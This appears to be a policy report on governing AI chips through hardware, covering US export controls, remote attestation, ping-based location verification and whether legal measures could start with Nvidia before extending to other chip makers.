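# Starting AI chip governance with Nvidia alone as a first step toward rules for every chip maker

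## AI chips, their makers and the features proposed for governing them

AI chip governance is the effort to oversee artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. The largest AI systems need many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies design, so rules on chips can reach developers that rules on software would miss. Researchers and members of the US Congress also want to build governance functions into the chips themselves. Some of these functions would let an outsider check where a chip is or what software it runs, and the strongest would stop the chip from working. One option is to start with Nvidia, the dominant seller, and include other makers later. Whether that is a good idea depends partly on what the chips are, what the law already requires of the companies that sell them, and how far the engineering has progressed.

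### The chips and the companies that design them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Most of these calculations multiply large tables of numbers, and an accelerator does many of them at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. The best-known accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images for video games.

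*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts high-end data-centre AI chips at less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. It also notes that a frontier developer typically trains a system on a very large number of them, for example more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100. Both figures favour regulation, since a rule about AI chips would leave almost every phone, car and laptop unaffected but still affect everyone who trains the most capable models.

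Nvidia and its American rival AMD sell AI chips to cloud companies, AI developers, universities and governments. Nvidia's recent generations of data-centre chips are Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design chips largely for their own data centres, called TPU, Trainium and Maia respectively, and most outside customers rent time on these chips rather than buy them. China has its own makers, led by Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Beijing discourages purchases of American chips to help these Chinese makers.

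"Maker" here means the company that designs a chip, which is seldom the company that manufactures it. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures most of Nvidia's chips, and it produced over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS also repeats the allegation that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. The designer matters most for governance features because it writes the firmware for its chips (the low-level software that starts and controls them) and holds the cryptographic keys needed for the chips to accept an update. Nvidia can therefore add a function to its own chips but not to AMD's or Huawei's.

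### Export controls and BIS

Much of the interest in such functions comes from US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which sensitive goods companies may export and to whom, grants or refuses licences, and enforces the rules. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The controls are based mainly on performance. A chip above set thresholds falls into category 3A090, and a computer containing such chips into 4A090, whichever company designed them. The controls also cover foreign-made chips that depend on US inputs and technology (Kondi, 2026, *Covert Compute*). Tom's Hardware reports that the United States bars Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell family from China and considers sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200 and AMD's MI325X case by case.

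The rules change often. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, but four months later it announced that it would not enforce it. A new rule formally rescinded most of the scheme on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. There is an exception for qualifying customers headquartered in the US. Exporters also need a licence to send chips to any data centre, wherever it is, that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026) explained in its announcement that companies could otherwise get round the limits on shipping chips by using the same chips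 remotely.

The data-centre requirement still applies to a chip after its first sale, through later transfers and changes of use. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls provide no way to confirm where a chip goes or who uses it afterwards. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, calls the present arrangement "kind of an honor-based system" in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. BIS can send inspectors, but Burga says in-person inspections are rare.

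Smuggling of advanced AI chips into China appears to be extensive, though nobody has a firm count. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 of them into the country in 2024 and 2025. There is much less direct evidence. Kondi, of the research nonprofit C4ADS, used public records to trace three routes: purchases by Chinese universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and companies with opaque owners. According to Tom's Hardware, the university purchases in the latest records came to 56 chips worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, the $13.4 million of shipments that Kondi found passing through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025 would be fewer than 500 chips. Customs data of this kind evidently capture a small part of the traffic, and a chip that could report its location would fill the gap.

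### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

A governance feature is a function in a chip, its firmware or its software that lets someone check or limit the chip's location or use. O'Gara and colleagues call the wider family "hardware-enabled mechanisms", but they stress that some need no new hardware. Recent AI chips already contain security functions that a new feature could use, so a change to the firmware or to the driver (the program through which a computer operates the chip) may be enough.

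Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester, sorted 20 proposed mechanisms by purpose and rated how ready each one is, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Several are not part of the chip, such as cloud companies' billing records, physical inspections and export controls. The features inside the chip fall into the following groups.

| Kind | Purpose | Example | Status in late 2026 |
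|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Shows what a chip is doing or where it is | Counters that record calculations, data traffic and power use | Exists on Nvidia's H100, for engineers' use |
| Verification | Lets an outsider confirm a claim about a chip | Remote attestation | Exists as a commercial security product |
| Enforcement | Restricts or stops a chip | A licence that must be renewed or the chip slows down | Only proposed |

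"Exists" needs qualifying in the first two rows. Nvidia built the H100's counters for debugging, and whoever controls the firmware interface can access them, so Ansari judges them the weakest basis for policing an owner who wants to cheat. A tamper-resistant meter that accurately counted every calculation is still a research project. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the necessary mechanisms, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Attestation is further along, but cloud companies use it against ordinary criminals and curious employees, which is much easier than resisting a government that can examine the chip in a laboratory.

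Enforcement features exist only as designs. In one, a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its time-limited licence expires. In another, thousands of small security blocks each shut off a piece of the chip's essential circuitry when their authorisation runs out. These blocks would take up little space, since 10,000 of them at 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The larger obstacles are technical and political. Ansari rates the off-switch as needing research and development, and expects many states to reject any arrangement that lets a foreign power disable their computers. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require location verification for advanced chips sent abroad. According to the CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, its text specifies no requirement for a kill switch or a geofence (a function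 that disables a chip outside an approved area).

Location checks don't fit neatly into either of the first two kinds. Ansari classes them as monitoring, while almost everyone else calls them "location verification". The ambiguity is harmless because the leading method uses attestation to identify the chip and a timing measurement to estimate its location.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation is a chip's cryptographic proof to a distant computer of its identity and of the software it is running. It rests on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The chip signs messages with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm the signature but cannot forge one. The sequence runs roughly like this:

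1. At the factory, the maker fuses a unique secret key into the chip and keeps a certificate for the public key that matches it.
2. Each time the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries the maker's signature and refuses anything else. It also records a fingerprint of what it has loaded, a short string of digits that would change if a single line of the code changed.
3. A distant server, the verifier, sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
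4. The chip puts the random number and the fingerprints into a report and signs the report with its secret key.
5. The server checks the signature against the maker's certificate, confirms that the random number is the one it has just sent, and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved versions.

Without the random number, an owner could record one good report, sell the chip, and replay the recording indefinitely.

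Nvidia's H100 has the necessary parts: keys fused in at manufacture, a start-up process that accepts only signed firmware, and signed reports that a separate secure processor can check. Their commercial purpose is to let customers rent chips in someone else's data centre without trusting the staff there. Mobile phones work in a loosely similar way. Each handset sends its unique number when it joins a network, and the network blocks handsets whose numbers are on a list of stolen phones.

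A valid report shows that a particular chip is running particular software, but not which country the chip is in, which company owns it or who is using it. The report is reliable only if the key stays secret, because an attacker who extracts the key can produce valid reports for a chip that is somewhere else or in pieces. Researchers have repeatedly broken a comparable technology, Intel's SGX, which creates a secure compartment on ordinary processors, and Ansari counts that history as a warning.

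A chip may also have the hardware for a governance feature that isn't used. Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but provides attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Most of the published proposals rely on the H100, which is a Hopper chip.

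### Finding a chip by timing its replies

Satellite navigation is a poor way to locate a chip. GPS signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes. They are also easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, cites a demonstration that cost the researchers about $200. The report is also the most detailed public account of the alternative, ping-based location verification, which estimates where a chip is from how quickly it answers signed messages from servers at known places.

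The servers are called landmarks. A landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. Without the signature, any computer near the landmark could reply in the chip's place. The landmark must also prove its identity if the chip is to rely on the result. Scott Best of Rambus, a chip-security firm, told Semiconductor Engineering that someone could put the chip in a private data centre with machines that impersonate well-known servers. The chip would then wrongly calculate that it is a few milliseconds from a place that is actually far away.

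Converting time into distance takes one physical fact. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, which is 200 km per millisecond. The clock measures the journey out and back, so the one-way time is half of the total:

greatest possible distance in km = (round-trip time in ms ÷ 2) × 200

A reply that arrives after 10 ms has spent at most 5 ms travelling in each direction. A signal covers 1,000 km in 5 ms, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. It may be much closer, because real cables bend, routers add delay, and the chip needs a moment to compute its signature. These delays can only increase the estimated distance, so they cannot make a distant chip look near.

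IAPS gives an example using measured internet travel times. A Japanese company buys a controlled chip and installs it in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. A signal takes 4.665 ms to travel one way between them, so the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. (The true distance is about 400 km.) In a second version, the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai. The one-way time rises to 24.24 ms and the limit to 4,848 km, a radius that covers Japan and much of China. The owner has then failed to demonstrate that the chip is in Japan, which gives an investigator a reason to call, though the result does not show that the chip is in Shanghai.

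This asymmetry is the method's main strength. A smuggler can slow a reply down, but that only widens the area where the chip might be. Passing the check requires a faster reply, and a private fibre line can bring the delay closer to the physical minimum but not below it. Shanghai is roughly 1,360 km from Osaka, so a perfectly straight fibre would need 6.8 ms each way, well over the Tokyo chip's 4.665 ms. A radio or laser link could in principle beat fibre, so a regulator might calculate with the speed of light in a vacuum instead, 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. The Tokyo chip's reply would then place it within 1,400 km of Osaka, a circle that just includes Shanghai, and the check could no longer clear an honest owner whose chip never left Japan. IAPS tried this stricter version on real ping times and expected such failures quite often, perhaps in more than half of cases.

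A ping cannot give a chip's exact address, because a single reply yields a distance but no direction. A circle with a radius of 1,000 km covers about three million square kilometres, nearly the area of India. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area, since the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. But internet traffic takes indirect routes, so a longer delay does not always mean a greater distance. IAPS found a round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. Researchers have brought the typical error below 10 km where many landmarks are nearby, but it can reach 1,000 km where there are few.

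Export controls often require only evidence that a chip is outside forbidden countries, not its address. A verifier can place a landmark near the permitted site and set a reply deadline that no chip in a forbidden country could meet. If the nearest forbidden territory is 1,500 km from the landmark, a reply within 15 ms shows that the chip is not in a forbidden country. When the distances are short, the deadline is hard to meet even for a chip at the permitted site. Kaliningrad, in Russia, is about 100 km from Gdansk in Poland, and telling the two apart would take a round trip of under 1 ms.

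IAPS estimated in 2024 that several dozen landmarks would be enough for the whole world and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is less optimistic. It judges pings, with physical inspections to follow up leads, to be the most feasible approach, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but says the method's shortcomings have had too little attention. One is that a chip has to be switched on and connected to answer, so pings reveal little while it is in a crate or a warehouse. Another is that if a smuggler can copy the secret key out of a chip in Shanghai, an ordinary computer in Tokyo can answer for it on time.

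Fleet Intelligence already uses communication delays and other server data to judge whether a chip is where it should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

Checking a chip's location by ping times cannot identify the customer using it, however good the landmarks. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes remote access as typically renting computing power from chips in another company's data centre. A chip in Malaysia can answer every ping on time from the building named on its licence while a company in Shanghai rents it.

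## What starting with Nvidia could mean, and the legal means for each version

Each chip designer controls the firmware and keys for its own products, so every governance feature has to start with some company's chips. Nvidia is the obvious candidate because it sells the most AI chips and the known smuggling cases mostly involve them. Starting with Nvidia could mean a company policy, a bargain, a government order or an act of Congress. These differ in how easily someone could abandon them and in whether they would ever apply to other chip makers.

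### What makes a first step a wedge

A wedge is a first step taken on a narrow target with the stated aim of extending it to the whole industry. Here, the first step would be an Nvidia-first scheme, meaning any arrangement, voluntary or required, under which governance features apply to Nvidia's chips before other makers' chips. A wedge also needs a commitment to extend the scheme that specifies who must act, which chips they must cover and by what date. For example, BIS could state that it will apply the same requirement to every chip in category 3A090 by a given date. A statement that the industry ought to follow Nvidia's lead would not be enough, because it commits nobody to act.

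A regime meant to cover only Nvidia permanently can look identical at the start to one meant to expand. A government might want location checks on Nvidia's chips only because smugglers want those chips, and have no plans for AMD's. A vendor-neutral rule, which applies to every chip that meets a technical definition regardless of who makes it, can also start small if the government phases it in. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), for example, defines the chips it covers by export category and names no company. It would require location checks first and possibly other mechanisms later, and AMD would have the same duties as Nvidia throughout.

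If officials lose interest after the first step, a phased vendor-neutral rule still binds AMD unless somebody repeals it, but a wedge stops at Nvidia because AMD has no legal duty until somebody imposes one. Anyone who prefers the wedge needs a reason to accept that risk. One possible reason is speed, because a single company can act while Congress is still debating. Another is that a rule for every chip maker may be hard to write before anyone has tried the technology at scale.

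An Nvidia-first scheme could take five forms.

| Version | Who decides | Who can reverse it | What it commits anyone to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia acts alone | Nvidia's management | Nvidia's management, at any time | Nothing |
| BIS sends Nvidia a letter or puts conditions on its licences | BIS, sometimes on instructions from elsewhere in the administration | BIS, without a public process | Nothing, unless BIS publishes a plan |
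| Nvidia agrees terms with the government | Nvidia and the administration | Either side, unless the terms include a penalty | Whatever the two sides write down; other makers owe nothing |
| A statute names Nvidia | Congress and the president | Congress by repeal, a court by striking it down, or in practice a president who does not enforce it | Whatever the text orders, which can include a dated extension |
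| A vendor-neutral threshold catches Nvidia first | BIS or Congress | Whoever set it, by moving the threshold | Other makers must comply once they cross it |

Only a statute or a threshold can bind another chip maker without a new decision. The other versions can still be a first step toward rules for every maker, but they would need a separate commitment to cover the others.

### Nvidia acts alone

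Nvidia needs no legal authority to put a function in its own firmware or to write terms into its sales contracts. On 30 November 2026, it announced a plan to require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence service, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia could stop supplying customers who refuse, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it has disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties.

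Nvidia's management can drop the requirement as freely as it adopted it, and management can change quickly. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, resigned in November 2026, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. The requirement also places no duty on anyone else. Martin reports that, in the same announcement, Nvidia urged Congress to pass a law backing the new remote-access rules. Those rules already apply to all chip makers, but they concern who may receive and rent chips, so a law backing them would not require AMD to build its own version of Fleet Intelligence.

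### BIS writes to Nvidia

BIS can impose a duty on one company by sending it an "is informed" letter, a notice that the company needs a licence for exports the published rules would otherwise allow without one. Under the regulations, an exporter needs a licence once BIS has informed it of an unacceptable risk, for example that the goods will serve a foreign military. BIS can give the notice orally if a written version follows within two working days. It does not publish the letters, so outsiders usually learn of one because the recipient must warn its shareholders.

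Nvidia received such a notice on 26 August 2022. WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* quotes Nvidia's filing, which describes a licence requirement, "effective immediately", for exports of the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China and Russia. ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* reports that the requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that equalled or beat the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales. Global Trade Alert's *Government restricts the export of NVIDIA chips to China and Russia* classes the measure as "firm-specific", which is only partly accurate because AMD reported restrictions at the same time (Fortune, 2022).

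Six weeks later, on 7 October 2022, BIS published the general controls on advanced chips, which used similar measures of performance and connection speed but applied to every designer. This is the best precedent for setting technical limits through letters to particular companies and then extending them to the whole industry.

But the precedent has limits. The public does not know whether BIS had promised anyone an extension or merely needed a stopgap while it finished drafting. The letters covered AMD from the start, so they don't show what happens when one maker has a burden and its main rival does not. An export ban is also easy to extend to more companies because they only have to stop selling, while a location-check requirement would make them write and test firmware, then support it for years.

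A 2025 letter to Nvidia did not lead to a wider rule. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay under the performance limits that BIS tightened in October 2023. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence for China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. AMD disclosed a similar restriction on its MI308. By August the administration had agreed to license both chips in return for a share of the revenue.

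A company that objects to a letter has few options in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most BIS decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge agencies for acting arbitrarily or skipping public comment. BIS can therefore issue letters quickly and withdraw them just as quickly.

One advantage of letters over general rules is that recipients can have no doubt about whether they have a duty. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, some exporters seem to have concluded that they could sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. Their mistake was partly understandable, because although BIS had required a licence for such sales since November 2023, it had moved part of that requirement into a different section of the regulations as part of the Diffusion Rule, as National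 Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* explains. BIS did not clarify until 31 May 2026 that the older requirement had been in force all along. Nvidia told reporters that this changed nothing for the company because a letter from the Commerce Department had already imposed the requirement, according to Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026).

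An industry source quoted by Khaleej Times said hundreds of thousands of chips had been exported through the gap. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, believed that Chinese companies had bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips this way. His account and Nvidia's could both be true, because a letter binds only the company that receives it, and server makers and distributors also export machines containing Nvidia's chips. If BIS used a letter to require location checks, those other exporters would not be bound by it either, unless Nvidia built the check into the firmware so that it travelled with the chip.

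### BIS puts conditions on Nvidia's licences

BIS could require the feature itself as a condition of an export licence. It can set licence terms such as who may use the goods or what reports the exporter must file, and it could also require each chip to pass remote attestation and answer location pings every week. Breaking the condition would violate export law, and BIS may revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice.

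BIS can attach demanding conditions to export licences, as it did for Nvidia's H200. Its January 2026 rule allowed sales to China only with independent testing in the United States, and capped shipments to China at half the volume sold to US customers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick insisted that Nvidia accept the terms, while the company was reportedly resisting some of them, including "know your customer" checks on its buyers, according to Finviz's *NVIDIA (NVDA) Must Comply with Strict U.S. Licensing Terms*. Licence conditions are therefore partly negotiated, and Nvidia can always refuse them by giving up the sales.

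Licence conditions apply only to chips that need an export licence, which leaves out chips installed in the US and chips bound for countries where exporters may sell freely. BIS extended the licence requirement to five more countries in November 2026, though exempt US customers still don't need a licence. Licences also expire, normally after four years, which may be before the owner retires the chip.

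BIS could attach a condition to Nvidia's licences and leave it off AMD's. Federal law keeps most licence information confidential, so the public might not find out. Secrecy would suit a quiet trial, but it is a poor fit for a first step toward rules for every chip maker, because that step depends on a stated aim that others can hold BIS to.

### Nvidia makes a deal with the government

In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 and AMD sell the MI308 in China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. The legal basis was weak. Later that month, Nvidia's finance chief Colette Kress told investors that the government had expressed an "expectation" of receiving the money but had not published a regulation requiring it, according to Fortune (2025). The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 Act forbids BIS from charging a fee to consider a licence application.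 Even if the parties called the payment voluntary, it would be hard to distinguish from a fee, because the company makes it to obtain a licence.

The administration later took a more careful route when it asked for 25% of H200 sales. Sri (2026) reported in *Nvidia’s China Shipments Hit New Hurdle As US Imposes Security Review* that the chips would pass through the United States for a security screening before going to China, an arrangement that helps the government take its share without breaking the rules on export taxes. Presumably the government can collect that share as an import duty when the chips arrive from Taiwan.

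Officials have offered the revenue share as a first step more openly than any other event so far. Fortune reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was presenting it as a model for other companies that want to sell sensitive technology to China. But nobody set a date or listed the companies, so it falls short of the commitment that a wedge requires. The terms also depended on the trade continuing, and by late 2026 Nvidia had told investors that it was no longer selling licensed H200s, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

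In a deal about governance features, Nvidia would presumably add a feature in return for easier exports. IAPS suggests the reasoning for such a trade when it argues that tracking chips could reduce the need for export bans or licence requirements covering whole countries. Easier exports would give Nvidia a reason to sign and other makers a reason to ask for the same terms. But a later administration could tighten the controls again, and Nvidia might then stop cooperating.

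A deal can be enforceable if it settles a violation of the law. In 2018 the Chinese telecoms company ZTE settled export-control violations by paying $1 billion and accepting a compliance team, chosen by BIS, for ten years. BIS also suspended an export ban that it could reactivate if ZTE broke the terms. A settlement like this could require a chip maker to install location checks and keep them running under several administrations. But it would bind only a company that had broken the law, and a penalty is an awkward model for companies that have done nothing wrong.

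Federal agencies buy AI chips and rent computing power, so the government can also use its contracts to require that chips support attestation or location checks. Purchasing rules generally call for open competition, so an agency must justify asking for one company's product by name, but it can routinely set a technical requirement open to any maker. An agency might write a neutral requirement that only Nvidia could meet at first, which would give other chip makers a commercial reason to catch up. The government's leverage is modest because agencies account for a small part of Nvidia's sales, and chips in federal laboratories are among the least likely to end up in China. Their known location does make them convenient for a trial.

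### Congress names Nvidia

A statute could order Nvidia by name to equip its chips with governance mechanisms, and order the Commerce Department to extend the duty to every other maker by a fixed date. This version would be the most public commitment and the hardest to undo, but also the hardest to obtain. In 2025 Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort, backed by the White House, to remove the Gain AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have let US companies buy AI chips before any went to China, as Eastland recounts. Nvidia would have even more reason to oppose a law that named only Nvidia.

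A law that names one company could also be challenged as a bill of attainder, which the Constitution forbids Congress to pass. A bill of attainder declares an identifiable party guilty and punishes it without a trial. Courts have generally not applied the ban to agencies, so BIS's letters and licence conditions raise no serious problem of this kind. The Supreme Court has not settled whether the ban protects companies, but lower courts have tested companies' claims as though it does.

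The leading case is *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977). After Richard Nixon resigned as president, he made an agreement that would have allowed the eventual destruction of his White House tapes. Congress passed a law ordering a federal agency to take custody of his tapes and papers, and Nixon sued. The Supreme Court ruled against him, holding that naming one person does not by itself make a law a bill of attainder. It found that Nixon was "a legitimate class of one" because earlier presidents' papers were already safe in libraries and only his needed urgent attention.

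The Court then asked whether the law punished him, and used three tests that courts still apply:

- whether the burden resembles historical punishments, such as imprisonment, banishment, confiscation or exclusion from a profession;
- whether the law reasonably serves a purpose other than punishment, given how heavy the burden is;
- whether the record shows that Congress intended to punish.

The Court also pointed out that the same statute created a commission to study the records of future presidents and other federal officials. The narrow start led to a wider rule in 1978, when the Presidential Records Act extended public ownership to the records of later presidents. The Court's point suggests that an extension clause would help an Nvidia statute in court, because a plan to cover every chip maker is evidence that Congress is dealing with a general problem and has merely started with one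 company.

*Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018) concerned a law that banned federal agencies from using products made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, because Congress feared the Russian government could exploit them. Kaspersky argued that Congress had singled it out and could have written a general rule instead. The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) rejected the claim, holding that the ban was a precaution to protect government computers and that Congress could act on the threat it considered most urgent. The burden was also small, since Kaspersky lost one customer and could still sell to everyone else. A duty on all of Nvidia's exports would affect more sales, but it would be much less severe than losing a customer if the feature is cheap to provide.

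The TikTok law imposed a far heavier burden. In 2024 Congress required ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, to sell the app or see it barred from US app stores. The law named both companies and set up a procedure for the president to add other apps controlled by foreign adversaries. In December 2024 the D.C. Circuit upheld it against several challenges, finding that it was not a bill of attainder because it served national security and did not amount to punishment. The Supreme Court also upheld the law in January 2025, but it considered only the First Amendment's protection of free speech, so its ruling adds little on attainder. The justices did accept that the government need not deal with every part of a problem at once, and that point carries over by analogy to a law that starts with Nvidia.

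These decisions are imperfect precedents for a law aimed at Nvidia. Kaspersky and TikTok lost largely because a foreign adversary might exploit them, and Nvidia is an American company. Congress would need a different reason to single it out, such as its share of exports or evidence that smugglers favour its chips. Nvidia is also a less natural "class of one" than Nixon was, because AMD's chips fall into the same export category and go to many of the same countries.

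A company can win such a case. In *Consolidated Edison v. Pataki* (2002), the federal appeals court in New York struck down a state law that barred one named electricity company from charging its customers for the costs of an outage at its nuclear plant. The legislature had blamed the company for the outage and made it bear those costs. A statute aimed at Nvidia would be vulnerable if Congress likewise wrote it as a response to what Nvidia had allowed to happen. This is a realistic concern. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, senators questioned Huang about Nvidia's compliance with export controls, and Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying about what he knew of the diversion of its chips, according to Eastland. Nvidia's lawyers would certainly quote hostile remarks like these, but a few of them are rarely enough, because courts look for unmistakable evidence of an intent to punish.

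A statute requiring location checks on Nvidia's chips would probably survive a legal challenge. Technical requirements for a product look like ordinary regulation, and detecting smuggling is a clear purpose other than punishment. A claim that the law treats Nvidia worse than AMD would probably fail, because courts give Congress wide latitude in economic regulation. The Supreme Court held in *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955) that "reform may take one step at a time". The legal risk would rise with the burden on Nvidia. For example, a statute that let the government switch off Nvidia's chips, while AMD sold chips with no such function, could cost Nvidia many of its foreign customers.

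Surviving in court does not guarantee enforcement. After the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law, President Trump postponed enforcing it several times during 2025.

### A threshold that catches Nvidia first

Congress or BIS could avoid naming a company by writing a definition that only Nvidia meets at first. Export controls already use performance per chip as a measure, but any threshold low enough to cover Nvidia's H100 would also cover AMD's MI300X. BIS rates chips by "total processing performance", roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of about 15,800. The MI300X does about 1,307 trillion, for a score of about 20,900.

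Nvidia stands out by volume, so a rule could cover, for example, any designer whose exports in the previous year totalled the equivalent of a million H100s. Nvidia might be the only company covered at first, and AMD would join automatically if its exports grew enough. Of the possible versions, this one comes closest to extending itself to every chip maker, though a small maker could stay below the threshold forever. The drafters would have to decide whether Google's shipments of its own TPUs to its data centres abroad count as exports. Companies also adapt to thresholds, as Nvidia did when it sold China slower versions of its chips after the 2022 rule, and then the H20 after the 2023 one.

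The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can write detailed thresholds without naming a maker, as its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), shows. The rule took effect on the day it was published, with 60 days for comments afterwards, so a general rule need not be much slower than a letter once officials have drafted it. The November rule's data-centre requirement applies when a data centre supplies more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, or the same computing power from any other maker's chips.

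The rule also sorts chip designers into groups. Contract manufacturers such as TSMC need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer counts as "approved" or "authorized". According to Holland & Knight, designers based in some countries, including Israel, cannot qualify as authorized. BIS has not linked this status to governance features. If it did, it could press almost every designer that relies on foreign factories to adopt them, and it could start with whichever designers it chose.

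Thresholds last only as long as officials keep them, as the fate of the Diffusion Rule showed. BIS may not be the agency that decides. It said in its press release that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

### Whether anyone defends starting with Nvidia

No author appears to have openly defended starting with Nvidia alone as a strategy for reaching the rest of the industry. This report reconstructs the strategy from partial proposals and from events. The nearest proposal, from IAPS, asks chip designers to experiment with location checks on chips at particularly high risk of diversion. That is a narrow, voluntary start, but it selects chips by risk, and any designer could take part. IAPS does not ask anyone to commit to a second step.

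Supporters of the Chip Security Act want to cover every maker from the beginning. Warren, who backs the bill, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Nvidia has started with its own chips, but it did so because of compliance troubles and has not claimed to set a rule for its competitors. In practice, BIS came closest to starting with Nvidia in its 2022 letters, but it never explained them as a strategy.

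There are plausible reasons for the silence. People who want governance features have little reason to ask for less than a general law while one might pass. Nvidia is unlikely to volunteer for a burden its competitors escape unless it expects something in return. AMD and Nvidia's other competitors gain from staying out of the argument.

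## Nvidia's tracking tool and the Chip Security Act

By early December 2026, Nvidia had announced its own Nvidia-first scheme, and Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on exported chips from every designer, including AMD. Nvidia's scheme uses Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that the company presented as optional in 2025 and now intends to make compulsory for some foreign customers. The scheme and the bill developed side by side for a year and a half, and Nvidia's software became evidence in the debate over the bill.

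### The bill as introduced, and the objections to it

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in the U.S. Senate and House in May 2025. That version would have given the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on covered chips before their export or transfer abroad. It covered mainly products in export categories 3A090 and 4A090. Companies with export licences would also have had to report promptly to BIS if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or hands, or that someone had tampered with it.

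The bill would have given Commerce one year to study more demanding functions, including ways to check what a chip is computing and to change how an illegally obtained chip works. Commerce would then have had up to two years to require any it judged appropriate. The text did not mention an off-switch, but software that disables a smuggled chip would count as changing how the chip works, so Commerce could have required it without going back to Congress.

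Nvidia opposed off-switches in August 2025, after some policymakers had suggested them for exported chips. It wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (a backdoor is a hidden way into a system) because hackers could use them to get in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). This is a good argument against an off-switch, since anyone who stole the means of control could shut down customers' computers. It is much weaker against a ping, because signing a number and sending it back gives the server no control over the chip.

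In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, joined the technology lobby TechNet and others in a letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. They called the location-tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before Congress legislated, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The request was reasonable, since the bill set a 180-day deadline and even Nvidia had not yet released a location check.

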